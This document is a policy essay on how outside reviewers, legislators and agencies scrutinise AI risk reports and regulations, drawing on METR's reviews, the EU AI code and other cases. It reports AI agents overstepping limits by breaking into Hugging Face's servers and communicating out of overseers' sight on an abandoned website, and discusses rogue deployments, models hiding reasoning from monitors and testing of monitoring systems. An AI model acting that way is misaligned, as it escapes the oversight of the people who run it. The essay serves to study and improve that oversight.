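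| Developers can count the operations reliably | The provision sinks | An engineer at a cloud company | The draft must say whether to count failed runs and the computing used to create training data |
| Models above the threshold are dangerous enough to justify the duties | The threshold should rise | An investor in start-ups | The leading models use about a hundred times as much computing |
| Small firms can afford to comply | Small firms need an exemption | An economist | A firm of forty people might have to hire two more just to write the reports |
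| The regulator can move the threshold in time | The bill needs another trigger | A former regulator | Agencies can take years to amend a rule |

The commissioner decides which claims to mark as minor, because drafters may be tempted to mark their weakest claims that way. In this example, only two of the five claims could force the drafters to drop the provision if they failed. If the others fail, the drafters can repair it.

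Suppose the researcher attacks the first claim with numbers. Epoch AI researchers estimated in 2024 that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance in language models had been halving about every eight months. Reducing a requirement from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ operations takes log₂ 10, or about 3.3, halvings. At that rate, a capability that requires ten times the threshold today would fit under it in about 27 months. Epoch's range for the halving time was roughly five to 14 months, so this could take anywhere from 17 to 47 months.

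The drafters might reply that the bill can require a yearly review of the threshold. The researcher could answer that a yearly review helps only if the regulator can act on it quickly, and could propose letting the regulator classify a smaller model as dangerous when test results justify it. The investor would probably object that developers could not then tell in advance whether the law applied to them. The drafters might meet both objections by granting this power only over models that fail a published test.

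The log would list the new power, its limit, and any unsettled questions, such as how often models trained with just under 10²⁵ operations fail such tests. That question is narrow enough to offer a prize for answering it, and a laboratory could start work on it the same week.

Before any testing, the critics and drafters should say how each possible result would change their position. METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute ran a pilot of this kind, asking eight experts and ten superforecasters how likely a rapid acceleration in AI progress would be under several hypothetical test results. The drafters might commit to lowering the threshold if one in ten of the smaller models failed. Without such a commitment, they can explain away almost any result.

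Publishing the exchange matters as much as holding it. METR already lists its disagreements with AI companies' risk reports item by item, and a bill's critics can do the same. A summary by the drafters ("reviewers raised some concerns about scope") would hide a strong objection and a weak reply.

### Fringe views, delay and staged reviews

Many scientists distrust adversarial review because of how politicians have tried to use it. In 2017 Scott Pruitt, head of the US Environmental Protection Agency, proposed a public "red team, blue team" debate on climate science. Climate scientists objected that it would give a few doubters the same weight as a large body of peer-reviewed evidence, and the White House stopped the plan.

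They were right to object, and an AI review can make the same mistake. In a table of the Carlsmith reviews, an estimate of 0.00002% takes up as much space as one of 3%. But the procedure above gives critics a claim to attack rather than a share of the speaking time, so a weak argument gets a short public reply. The commissioner should also say how common each view is among people who know the subject, though an unusual view may still deserve a place. It is harder to say who is on the fringe about whether AI will cause a catastrophe, because nobody has evidence comparable to a century of temperature records.

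Delay is a more serious problem. The 2023 collaboration took eight weeks and, if the median hours were typical, about 1,200 hours of participants' time. A legislature can't do that for every clause. It could review the two claims that might undermine the threshold in about six weeks: one for listing claims, two for objections, one for replies, one for the critics' second turn and one for publication. The review should stop on a date announced in advance, whether or not the participants have reached agreement. Otherwise opponents can block a bill by continuing to object, and the forecasters' experience suggests that some would do so sincerely.

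Drafters can also stage a review by picking mild critics, showing them an easy list of claims and changing nothing in response. A log with no changes isn't proof that the review was staged, since a good bill may survive criticism intact, but a log that contains only corrected spelling and clearer definitions should make readers suspicious. Having the opponent check the list of claims makes staging harder, as does letting someone other than the drafters choose the critics.

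The critics are the best judges of how the drafters handled their objections. The commissioner can ask each critic for two signed sentences, one on whether the drafters stated the claim fairly and one on whether the reply answered the objection, and publish them unedited. The commissioner should also publish the number of reviews received and the number withheld, as Open Philanthropy did when its list mentioned the economist. If three of five critics say the drafters answered an objection the critics never made, a legislator can understand that without knowing anything about AI.

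## Giving reviewers access and the right to publish

Anyone can read a draft bill, so critics can review it without asking permission. A company's risk report is harder to review because most of the evidence behind it stays inside the company. To see that evidence, a reviewer has to accept the company's conditions, some of which restrict what the reviewer can publish.

METR, the evaluator that refuses payment from AI companies, has worked under several sets of conditions since 2025 and published many of them. The published conditions show what a reviewer can get by asking and what METR gave up in return.

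### Terms to settle before the work starts

| Term | What to ask for | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Documents and models | The unredacted text, the data behind its main claims, and the model itself if the claims are about its abilities | The company picks the files or dates, and the problem lies outside them |
| Staff | Private interviews with people the reviewer chooses | Too few people agree to talk |
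| Confidentiality | A written list of what is secret and for how long | The reviewer can't comment on the company at all |
| Redactions | Cuts only for security or trade secrets, each marked in the text | Readers don't know that anything is missing |
| Publication | A deadline for the company's comments, and no veto | The review never appears |
| Protection for staff | A promise not to punish truthful answers to the reviewer's questions | A contact loses their job and colleagues stop talking |

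The same terms apply when a ministry asks for a review of its bill. Reviewers then get access to the cost estimates, the companies' private submissions, and the officials who drafted the clauses.

Some of the evidence a reviewer needs may not be in any document. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes a way to obtain it. METR sent Anthropic an *assurance checklist* of assumptions that METR expected its assessment to depend on, and asked the company to confirm each one. Several concerned the model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. If training punishes a model for writing down bad intentions, the model may learn to hide them from people who monitor its reasoning.

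Anthropic first answered that training had put negligible pressure on the chain of thought. When METR asked for details, the company investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. The first answer could have been an honest mistake, so reviewers have good reason to ask for details even from a company they trust.

METR also wanted to interview employees who had not seen Anthropic's answers, to check whether their accounts matched. Anthropic asked for volunteers and let METR contact other employees privately. By the time the review came out, METR had interviewed one person. It noticed no substantial inconsistencies, but one interview is too few to check much, so a reviewer should agree on a minimum number of interviews at the start. In a later thread about the pilot, METR said that it had taken many of Anthropic's answers on trust and that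 its methods would not withstand a developer trying to game the review.

Reviewers who work inside a company can test some claims for themselves. According to METR's *Updates* page, a METR employee spent three weeks in early 2026 attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents. Later, a METR employee and a Redwood Research employee did the same at OpenAI. Both exercises uncovered new vulnerabilities. A reviewer who only read the companies' descriptions of their monitoring would probably have missed them.

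Companies will ask how the reviewer protects their secrets. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of secrecy, animal codenames for unreleased models, and training in which new staff practise answering awkward questions. Only the people evaluating an unreleased model can see its outputs. Even so, METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen an access key for public models, though it believed they had not reached anything sensitive.

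Confidentiality also limits what reviewers can say in public. METR tells its staff to base any comment about an AI company on public information and to avoid sweeping statements, such as a claim that no company has a model close to some ability. Companies probably wouldn't give METR access otherwise. But the policy means that some of the people who know most about unreleased models can't answer a legislator's questions about them, so their silence doesn't imply approval.

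For redactions, the 2025 pilot set a good example. Anthropic asked METR to comment publicly on four things:

- what kind of information the company had removed, and how much
- whether METR agreed with the stated reasons
- whether the cuts struck a fair balance between the company's interests and the public's
- whether any of them mattered to METR's disagreements with the report

METR found the cuts reasonable and confirmed that Anthropic had marked each one where it occurred. It also got the company to summarise some hidden information about how its models differed. Readers still had to trust METR's judgement of the cuts, but they could see where each one had been made.

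A sponsor with a veto over publication can block findings that would cost it money. Betty Dong, a pharmacist at the University of California, San Francisco, found the thyroid drug Synthroid interchangeable with three competing versions in a study paid for by Synthroid's maker. Her contract required the company's written consent to publish. In January 1995, shortly before the paper was due to appear in a leading medical journal, she withdrew it under pressure from the company, and it did not appear until 1997. In 2001 the editors of several major medical journals said they would refuse studies whose sponsors could withhold publication, but AI reviews have no such rule.

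### The survey of 16 employees

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that its model Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. The fear is that an AI able to do researchers' jobs could speed up the development of weapons or more powerful AI beyond anyone's control. Opus 4.6 did so well on most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work that the tests could no longer show its limits. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

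METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* describes the crucial question in a survey of 16 employees, which Anthropic used to support the claim that the risk was "very low". The question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level Anthropic researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software and tools around it. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so if all 16 employees had put the chance at 40%, every answer would have fallen in the safest category.

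Five of the 16 did not choose that answer at first. Anthropic followed up with those five and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed them hard, but it saw only summaries of the conversations. Following up only on the high answers is a problem even if every conversation was fair, because employees who misread the question and answered too low had no chance to correct their answers.

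One of the five employees never directly answered the question, but Anthropic wrote that "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold". METR said an accurate summary would have been that fifteen people put the chance below 50% after the follow-up and one did not directly answer. One missing answer doesn't change much, but METR learned about it only from private correspondence. Anthropic had already published that five employees first answered differently, so a careful outsider could have questioned the follow-up but could not have found the missing answer.

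METR had other criticisms:

- **Wording.** The survey opened by telling employees that it was a main input for ruling a higher danger level in or out. The table with the crucial question referred to capabilities "we don't expect to see".
- **Self-assessment.** People judge AI's effect on their own work badly. In METR's 2025 trial with 16 experienced programmers, they believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower.
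- **Partial automation.** An AI that ran all the experiments while humans chose the direction could still speed up progress dramatically.
- **Other sciences.** Anthropic assumed that AI research would be automated before other dangerous fields, but gave no explicit argument for it. METR thought this likely, but said it lacked the expertise to check fields such as biology.

METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion anyway, citing its own tests of the model and the lack of credible reports that Opus 4.6 had automated any dangerous field after months of public use. That lack of reports is good evidence about Opus 4.6, but it wasn't available when Anthropic decided to release the model. If the survey had been wrong, the public would have found out by using the model, and with a more dangerous model that would be too late.

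### What "no critical issues" means

METR grades each issue as minor, significant or critical. A minor issue is very unlikely to change the report's main conclusion. A significant issue creates real doubt about a claim but does not overturn the conclusion, and a critical issue is likely to affect the conclusion. METR found no critical issues in the section on automated research.

That is less favorable to Anthropic than it sounds, because the grades depend on whether the reviewer believes the conclusion, and METR had reasons to believe it that weren't in Anthropic's report. METR said that without those reasons it would probably have asked for much more information, and would have called some issues critical if the answers were inadequate. A company could therefore avoid a critical grade with a badly argued report whose conclusion happened to be right.

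METR records separately how well the report argues for each claim and whether METR agrees with it. For the main claim, METR rated the argument as having "significant issue(s)" but marked the claim itself "agree". A commissioner should ask for both judgements and publish them side by side, because a legislator needs to know whether the company's method would catch a dangerous model next time.

### Nine weeks and an unused veto

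| Date in 2026 | Step |
|---|---|
| 6 March | Anthropic shared a confidential document with supporting evidence |
| 25 March | METR sent Anthropic a draft list of disagreements |
| 14 April | METR sent a draft of its review |
| 27 April | METR sent two finished versions |
| 8 May | METR published |

The review took 52 days, even though it covered only one section of one report and METR already knew the model from an earlier review. Publication came 11 days later. Outside reviewers will need the documents on the first day if they are to use the 60- to 90-day wait in Amodei's proposal.

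Under a non-disclosure agreement, Anthropic checked the review for sensitive information before publication and redacted nothing. But it also had a general power to veto the review, which METR attributed to the process still being a pilot. METR said it wanted future agreements to cover redactions only.

Anthropic did not use the veto, and the published review is critical enough to suggest that the veto did little harm here. This is not certain, because reviewers who know that a company can stop publication may soften a draft before anyone objects. Anthropic reduced the danger by letting METR say publicly, throughout the process, that the review was under way. If the review had never appeared, people would have asked why. A reviewer who can't get a veto removed should at least insist on this permission, since a veto is most useful to a company when nobody knows that the review exists.

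### What readers lose when faults are settled privately

An earlier version of METR's 2025 pilot review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, and the published version listed 9 minor and 3 significant ones. Some of those 12 were new, so at least 12 of the original 23 had been removed. METR says that Anthropic addressed many of its points by revising the report, but the published review doesn't list the removed issues or the reasons. In each case, Anthropic may have corrected an error, or METR may have accepted an explanation.

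Settling faults this way improves the final report, and a company will probably admit a mistake more readily in a private message than in public. A reader who only wants to know whether the final text is sound loses almost nothing.

But outsiders review only a small part of what AI companies publish about risk. METR reviewed one section of Anthropic's February report and two of its August report. The 23 issues in the early list are a better guide to how many errors to expect in the other sections than the 12 in the published list, because the early list describes the company's work before a reviewer had helped to fix it.

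METR's practice improved in 2026. In March, METR (2026) published separate reviews of two versions of Anthropic's report on sabotage by Opus 4.6. It also published two reviews of the section on automated research, one of the text as Anthropic first published it and another that took expected corrections into account. METR advised readers to use the original review. By a count of the items, the original review had five significant and four minor issues, and the updated one had four and three. An appendix explains the two removed issues, which were the missing survey answer and Anthropic's omission of the word "modest" when describing the improvements to the software around the model.

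The disagreements that METR sent on 25 March are still private, so some may have disappeared before either version was finished. A short log would solve this by recording, for each issue the reviewer raised, whether the company corrected the text, the reviewer withdrew the point, or the two still disagree. If an issue involves a trade secret, the entry can refer to it simply as "a detail of training".

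### Reviews the company can't veto

In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, METR examined whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a *rogue deployment*, meaning a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR got access to each company's most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning. It concluded that the agents plausibly could start small rogue deployments but lacked the means to make them hard to shut down.

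None of the companies had the right to approve the final report, but they still had some influence over it. METR could use a company's private information only with that company's approval, and it noted a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant. All four companies saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made small changes after their comments.

A company could also leave the project without public notice at any point before it approved the use of its information. Readers therefore can't tell whether the four companies that finished were the only ones that started, or whether others dropped out when the findings began to look bad. A reviewer should publish the list of participants at the start. Some companies may refuse to join on those terms, but the public would then know which ones had refused.

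The terms of METR's recent reviews differ considerably:

| Review | The company's power over publication | Redactions |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic pilot, October 2025 | Checked the text first, on an informal understanding that this was only to protect secrets | None in METR's review |
| Anthropic's section on automated research, May 2026 | Could veto the whole review | None |
| Four companies, May 2026 | No veto over the report, but a company could quit silently | Some, noted only when highly relevant |
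| OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, August 2026 | No general veto in the published terms | OpenAI could remove any non-public information |

The last of these was an investigation of a real incident in July, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. OpenAI limited them to thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, though their private report to the company contained over a hundred. They were allowed to describe the terms of the work, and they stated at the top of the public report that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions.

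The review's scope probably mattered more than the redactions. OpenAI set the investigation period as 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the records the reviewers examined came from the last week of it. The review excluded earlier incidents, OpenAI's own investigation and its plans to prevent a repeat. In a September letter to OpenAI's chief executive, Senator Blumenthal (2026) wrote that researchers had since found nearly 20,000 posts, apparently by OpenAI's agents, on an abandoned German website that the agents had used to communicate for weeks. He asked whether the company had restricted the audit or refused any request for data.

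OpenAI was more helpful than the letter implies. METR had planned a single two-day visit, but OpenAI invited the team back twice, once to provide more complete data after the reviewers complained of gaps. METR called the company very forthcoming. Both accounts can be true, since OpenAI could answer every question about one week and still leave the public with a poor understanding of the whole episode. An agreement should let the reviewer expand the review's scope when relevant evidence falls outside it, or at least let the reviewer publish each request the company turned down.

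Reviewers can test a model that is free to download without the company's agreement. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists a 2025 evaluation of the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen with "no company involvement". Reviewers of such models can publish whatever they find, but they won't see how the developer trained the model or how it behaves inside the company.

### When the company's own model does the review

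Anthropic had its own model, Claude, review its August 2026 risk report. Claude has no salary or career to lose, and it can read confidential files without the risk that they will leave the company. It can check every page of a long report in minutes. These are good reasons to run such a review before publication as an internal check.

A Claude model's review of a report on Claude models is not independent. Anthropic trains the reviewing model, decides which documents it sees, writes its instructions and chooses whether to publish the result. If a review is harsh, the company can change the instructions and try again. The model may also share blind spots with the people who trained it and with the models the report is about. A favourable review is little evidence that Claude models don't deceive their developers, since a deceptive model could write one too.

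Publishing the instructions and the results of every attempt would help, as would testing the reviewer on mistakes people have already found. For example, Anthropic could give Claude the original February report and the survey records and see whether it notices the missing answer. Anthropic would have to use a version of Claude that had not learned about the case from METR's review.

METR, an outside group, published a review of the August report's section on misalignment in high-stakes settings on 20 October and a review of its section on automated research on 5 November. The reviews came about two and three months after the report, a long time when a company releases a new model every few months.

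Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's board, also had the power to request an external review of the August report. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz noted that the trust had not used this power and said he would at least do so next time. The trust is part of Anthropic's own governance, so it isn't neutral. But having the trust choose the reviewer, rather than the managers who wrote the report, would remove one reason for the reviewer to be gentle.

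### Staying on good terms

Reviewers who depend on a company for access have a reason to be gentle, even if the company can't veto what they publish. METR admits that its work depends on good relationships with AI companies, and that this affected both the design of its four-company report and smaller decisions, such as which redactions to resist. It tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies, and it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its main findings.

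The last point may be less worrying than it sounds, since any careful writer drops weak claims. But METR doesn't mention a similar effort to find and remove weak claims in a company's favor. If a reviewer applies a stricter standard to criticism than to praise, the report will be too favorable even if every sentence is true.

In the Hugging Face report, METR similarly admits to worrying that harsh treatment might discourage companies from inviting outsiders to investigate future incidents. It says this worry influenced its decisions while drafting, editing and agreeing on redactions. METR also changed the report's emphasis and tone after comments from OpenAI, though it stands by its conclusions. Its concern about future access is reasonable, since nobody was required to let it in, and a legal duty to admit evaluators would reduce that concern.

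Few reviewers are this frank, and those who say nothing may be under just as much pressure. A commissioner could ask every reviewer to state in the published report whether concern about future access affected any finding.

### The OpenAI dismissals

The company's employees also take risks when they help a reviewer. On 1 October 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety staff: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, and that Korbak was METR's technical contact there. Wang was a programme manager on the safety team.

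OpenAI said an investigation had found that all three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). OpenAI told Forlini it had found a pattern of misconduct, and did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident. The company said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", in a statement quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

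The researchers dispute this. Korbak says OpenAI told him, verbally and not in writing, that it fired him over how he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang says the company accused her of accessing an executive's email. She says OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting, and that she had asked IT to remove it when she no longer needed it. Balesni believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. Their joint letter says he had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it, ABC News reported.

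In the letter, they also denied leaking concerns about OpenAI's newest model to the press. They feared the company might use their dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or giving outside auditors much less access.

Neither side has published enough to settle the matter. Someone whose job is to talk to an auditor can still share things with the auditor without permission, and a company may have good legal reasons not to discuss its former staff. OpenAI may also have had a different reason for each person, since Wang's account does not involve METR. But an accusation as vague as mishandling sensitive information is hard to answer, and Korbak says he never got the reason in writing. It would help to know which rule OpenAI thinks he broke, and whether it has treated other employees the same way for similar conduct.

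The researchers' fear about METR had not come true by late October, when METR published its three-week test of OpenAI's monitoring systems. That is weak evidence, because METR may have run the test before the dismissals.

Other employees could become more cautious whatever the truth is. An engineer who gets a question from an outside evaluator next month will know that METR's contact lost his job, but not what he did wrong. The safest response is to say less, and the reviewer may never notice that the answer is incomplete.

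A better agreement could have prevented some of this dispute. It would name the employees who may speak to the reviewer and list what they can share without asking. If the company thought a contact had gone too far, it would have to tell the reviewer and give the contact its reasons in writing. The reviewer would be free to publish that a contact had been removed during the review or soon after. The company could still dismiss someone for stealing secrets, but it would have to explain how that differed from answering the reviewer's questions.

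### Why whistleblower laws don't cover this well

OpenAI has faced similar accusations before. In 2024 it dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had reviewed the Carlsmith report. He says the company objected to his sharing a safety document with three outside researchers, after he had removed what he thought was sensitive. OpenAI denied that the concerns he had raised led to his departure.

Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #8* covers that case and the company's non-disparagement agreements, which barred former employees from criticising it. Those who refused to sign risked losing shares they had already earned. After the agreements became public, OpenAI said it would not enforce them. In June 2024, current and former employees of AI companies published a letter calling for a "right to warn", including protection for people who go public after internal channels have failed.

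California's SB 53 now forbids frontier AI developers to punish employees who work on the risk of serious safety incidents for reporting a specific and substantial danger, or a breach of the law. But it protects reports only to certain people, mainly the state attorney general, federal authorities and those inside the company who can investigate or fix the problem, and not to a private evaluator such as METR. Most of what a reviewer needs to hear also isn't a report of wrongdoing. For example, an employee who says that only 15 of 16 colleagues answered a question is correcting a document, and would probably struggle to show that the missing answer posed a substantial danger.

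Legislators could extend the protection to truthful answers given to a licensed evaluator during an official review. Until they do, the contract between the reviewer and the company has to provide it. Employees usually aren't parties to that contract and may be unable to enforce it, so the company should promise the same protection in writing to each employee it makes available to the reviewer.

Reviewers can also ask whether anyone has complained internally. In 2025 METR asked Anthropic about whistleblowing connected with its risk report, and the company replied that it had received no reports of non-compliance related to sabotage risks. But it would also receive no reports if employees were afraid to complain, so private interviews with a few of them would be more informative.

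### Government testers who may not be free to publish

A public agency can avoid many of these problems because it doesn't need a company's goodwill to survive, but it still answers to its own superiors. There are also claims that CAISI, the American testing centre whose director lasted four days, was told to stop publishing its findings and that its staff report informally to the White House.

These are claims, and it matters who made any such decision and why. Some results can reasonably be kept secret. If CAISI finds that a model can help attack a power grid, the details should not appear online. But there is no good reason to hide that the test took place or that the model failed it.

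CAISI's publications offer a partial check. In September 2025 it published an evaluation that found models from the Chinese company DeepSeek inferior to American ones in several respects. If it kept testing American models but published nothing about them, the first claim would become more plausible. The gap could also have an innocent explanation, such as a staff shortage or agreements that let companies keep results private. CAISI could clear this up by listing its finished tests and their dates, even if it withheld the results.

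Informal reporting is harder to check. A report sent up through the Commerce Department should leave a written record that Congress can ask for, while a phone call to a White House adviser may leave none. Officials facing a security problem may prefer a call because it is the fastest way to get an answer. But if the adviser then asks for a softer conclusion, there is no earlier version to compare with the final one, unlike with METR's two reviews.

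If CAISI can't publish unwelcome findings, it isn't independent, however good its tests are. Congress addressed a similar problem for inspectors general, who investigate federal agencies from the inside and must report to Congress twice a year. The agency head passes on each report and can add comments but can't change the findings.

That protects the reports, but it gives less protection to the people who write them. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general without giving Congress the 30 days' notice that the law requires. A law for CAISI could account for such dismissals by making publication automatic. The centre would give Congress a dated summary of each test when the test finished, and publish a version without the dangerous details 60 days later, whether or not the director who signed it was still in office.

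## Making the rule-writers answer, and judging the result

The people who wrote a rule can ignore a review of it, even one that is independent and published in full. The simplest protection is to require them to reply to each serious objection. Because they could just write "noted" beside every comment, someone who did not write the rule should read the replies and send back the empty ones.

Reviewers who still disagree need a way to publish a minority opinion, so that readers can see arguments the majority would have left out. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the 1986 *Challenger* disaster, threatened to take his name off its report unless it included his own findings. In the resulting appendix, he reported that NASA's managers had put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000, while working engineers put it nearer 1 in 100.

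Setting a date to revisit the rule helps with objections that nobody can settle yet, provided the rule-writers say in advance what evidence they will consider.

### Comments that a court can enforce

Under a 1946 American law, a federal agency that wants to make a binding rule must normally publish a proposal, take comments from anyone and explain its final version. This process is called *notice and comment*. Courts also require the agency to answer every significant comment, and they can block a rule if it doesn't.

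In June 2024 the Supreme Court suspended a federal plan to reduce smog that drifts across state lines, because the Environmental Protection Agency had probably failed to answer one objection properly. The objection was that the plan's cost calculations might not hold if some states dropped out. Four justices dissented, partly because they doubted that anyone had clearly raised it. The ruling gives agencies a strong reason to answer objections, but it also encourages opponents to submit hundreds of them and look for one that the agency missed.

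Agencies have to weigh arguments rather than count comments, and counts can mislead. The US communications regulator received about 22 million comments on internet rules in 2017, and New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake.

Notice and comment gives much less protection before the agency publishes its proposal. Wendy Wagner and colleagues studied 90 EPA rules on toxic air pollution and found that, at this stage, industry had about 170 times as many informal contacts with the agency as public-interest groups. The White House also reviews important drafts before the public sees them. Notice and comment doesn't apply to bills or to voluntary agreements, which so far include most American arrangements for testing frontier AI.

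### The IPCC's editors and its governments

The UN's climate panel, the IPCC, relies on editors rather than a court to check how its authors respond to reviewers. Its 2021 report on climate science had 234 authors, who dealt with 78,007 review comments, and the panel published the comments with the replies. Each chapter had *review editors*, scientists who had not written it. Their job is to check that the authors have given every substantive comment proper consideration and that the text reflects genuine controversies.

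The editors can advise the authors but can't overrule them, and this has let an error through. The IPCC's 2007 report wrongly stated that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035, even though reviewers, including Japan's government, had questioned the passage before publication. An outside inquiry in 2010 recommended strengthening the editors' authority. A published reply lets outsiders discover afterwards that the authors dismissed a good objection, but only an editor with some power can prevent that before publication.

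Governments then approve the short summary for policymakers line by line, by consensus. This helps protect the science, because a government can hardly disown a sentence it has accepted. The authors are also in the room and can refuse wording that contradicts their chapters. But any government can withhold consent until an awkward sentence is removed. At a 2014 meeting in Berlin, governments removed figures that grouped countries' emissions by income. Robert Stavins, a Harvard economist who helped lead the chapter on international cooperation, wrote that they also cut almost 75% of the summary's text on his subject.

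The full chapters kept the material, so a patient reader could still find it. A body that lets governments approve its summary should always publish the experts' version too, because the main danger is omissions, which readers don't notice.

### How the EU chose the drafters of its AI code

The EU's AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, sets duties for companies that make general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT. Legislators added the concept of general-purpose models late, and *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out that they left the provisions relatively underspecified. A code of practice was meant to supply the detail. Companies that follow the code can use it to show that they comply with the Act, while those that refuse have to show it some other way.

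The code is voluntary but important. The AI Office, the European Commission unit that enforces these duties, gained its powers on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information three weeks later, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

To draft the code, the AI Office chose 13 chairs and vice-chairs from academics and independent experts who had volunteered. The European AI Office's *Call for Expression of Interest* (2024) required them to have no financial or other interest that could affect their independence, and to declare any direct or indirect interest in the code. It said only that the office "might" publish the declarations. The work was unpaid, though it took up part of every week for months. A week before the first meeting, Bertuzzi (2024) reported in *EU lawmakers question commission's selection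 of chairs* that three members of the European Parliament had questioned how the Commission was making the appointments.

The ban on financial interests was stricter than any rule the UN later set for its AI panel, which includes company employees. The ban did less to bring in people with different outlooks. The official biographies, reproduced by IEU Monitoring (2024), show that one vice-chair had co-founded Britain's AI Safety Institute and another had helped to build its technical teams. Six of the 13 also worked on or advised the International AI Safety Report, discussed below. One of the six, Rishi Bommasani, was also a lead author of California's report on frontier AI.

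The AI Office also hired two consultancies, Wavestone and Intellera, and a think tank, the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), to support the drafting. Two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, investigated them. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* found that Wavestone was helping Microsoft introduce its AI assistant in French companies, and won a Microsoft partner award while working on the code. Accenture, which sells generative AI services, had bought Intellera. CEPS counted Apple, Amazon's cloud business, Google, Meta and Microsoft among its paying members.

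The groups complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions (Kroet, 2025, *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*). The seriousness of the conflict depends on what the contractors did. Organising meetings gives a consultant little influence over a rule. But the groups' sources said that the contractors also reviewed or summarised written comments, and the chairs received 354 submissions on the first draft alone. A person who summarises comments can weaken a review by leaving out objections.

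### Who got into the room

Nearly 1,000 people and organisations took part, including companies, academics, authors' groups and human rights campaigners. They met online in four working groups and could comment in writing on three drafts. The process was unusually open for a technical rule.

The companies that make the models had an additional series of separate workshops with the chairs. The AI Office announced these at the outset, explaining that the code was mainly addressed to those companies. This is a fair reason, since drafters need to know which tests a developer can run. The office also promised to give all participants the minutes.

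According to Corporate Europe Observatory's sources, it did not distribute them. Fifteen of the invited companies, nearly half, were American. Other participants typed questions into an online tool and voted for the ones they liked. In the meetings they could not unmute themselves and could react to a speaker only with emojis. Civil society groups got one workshop of their own, after the third draft, and one participant says the organisers told them that only minor changes were still possible.

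Corporate Europe Observatory campaigns against corporate lobbying, and several of its sources were anonymous. The Commission rejected its account. A spokesman said that "no one received any 'structural favouring'" and that everyone "had the same opportunity to engage in the process through the same channels" (Kroet, 2025, *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*). The second claim is hard to believe, because the Commission's own timetable lists a fourth round of provider workshops for March 2025 (European Commission, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*). The Commission would have done better to defend the workshops and publish the minutes.

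### What changed between drafts

The biggest dispute was over which dangers a company must check for. *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU* (Torchio and Goodger, 2025) traces this provision and others through the four versions.

| Draft | Dangers to assess | Other changes |
|---|---|---|
| First, November 2024 | One list of six systemic risks | Rules on copyright for developers and for those who build on their models |
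| Second, December 2024 | Two tiers, with some risks only "for consideration" | – |
| Third, March 2025 | Illegal large-scale discrimination moves to the optional tier | Several copyright duties become "reasonable efforts" |
| Final, July 2025 | No tiers, but companies must analyse whether other risks are systemic | Whistleblower protection and adequacy assessments go, while outside evaluation stays |

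Corporate Europe Observatory obtained lobby papers in which Google and Microsoft had asked, in identical words, for the change on discrimination. The shared wording is good evidence that the two rivals coordinated, and it makes their influence on the third draft plausible. It doesn't prove that influence, because the drafters gave their own reason for the change. As the law firm Gilbert + Tobin summarises it, people can put a general-purpose model to many uses its developer knows nothing about, so the businesses that build those applications should answer for human rights violations.

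Critics answered that argument on its merits. A civil society letter, CDT's *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), objected that the draft had also made protections against child sexual abuse material voluntary. Seven members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the AI Act also protested, according to Agence Europe's *Latest version of General Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Pressure from critics also had an effect, and the final text partly reversed the draft's changes. It does not list discrimination among the risks that every company must assess, but it names fundamental rights as a possible source of systemic risk.

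Only the companies could apply pressure by refusing to sign. Meta announced in February 2025, five months before the final text, that it would not sign. Nemitz and Oueslati (2025), in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, argue that some officials had come to measure success by whether big companies signed, which let the companies bargain over the content. (Nemitz was a senior Commission official until 2025, and Oueslati works for a non-profit that follows the Act.) The US government added to the pressure with a letter criticising the code.

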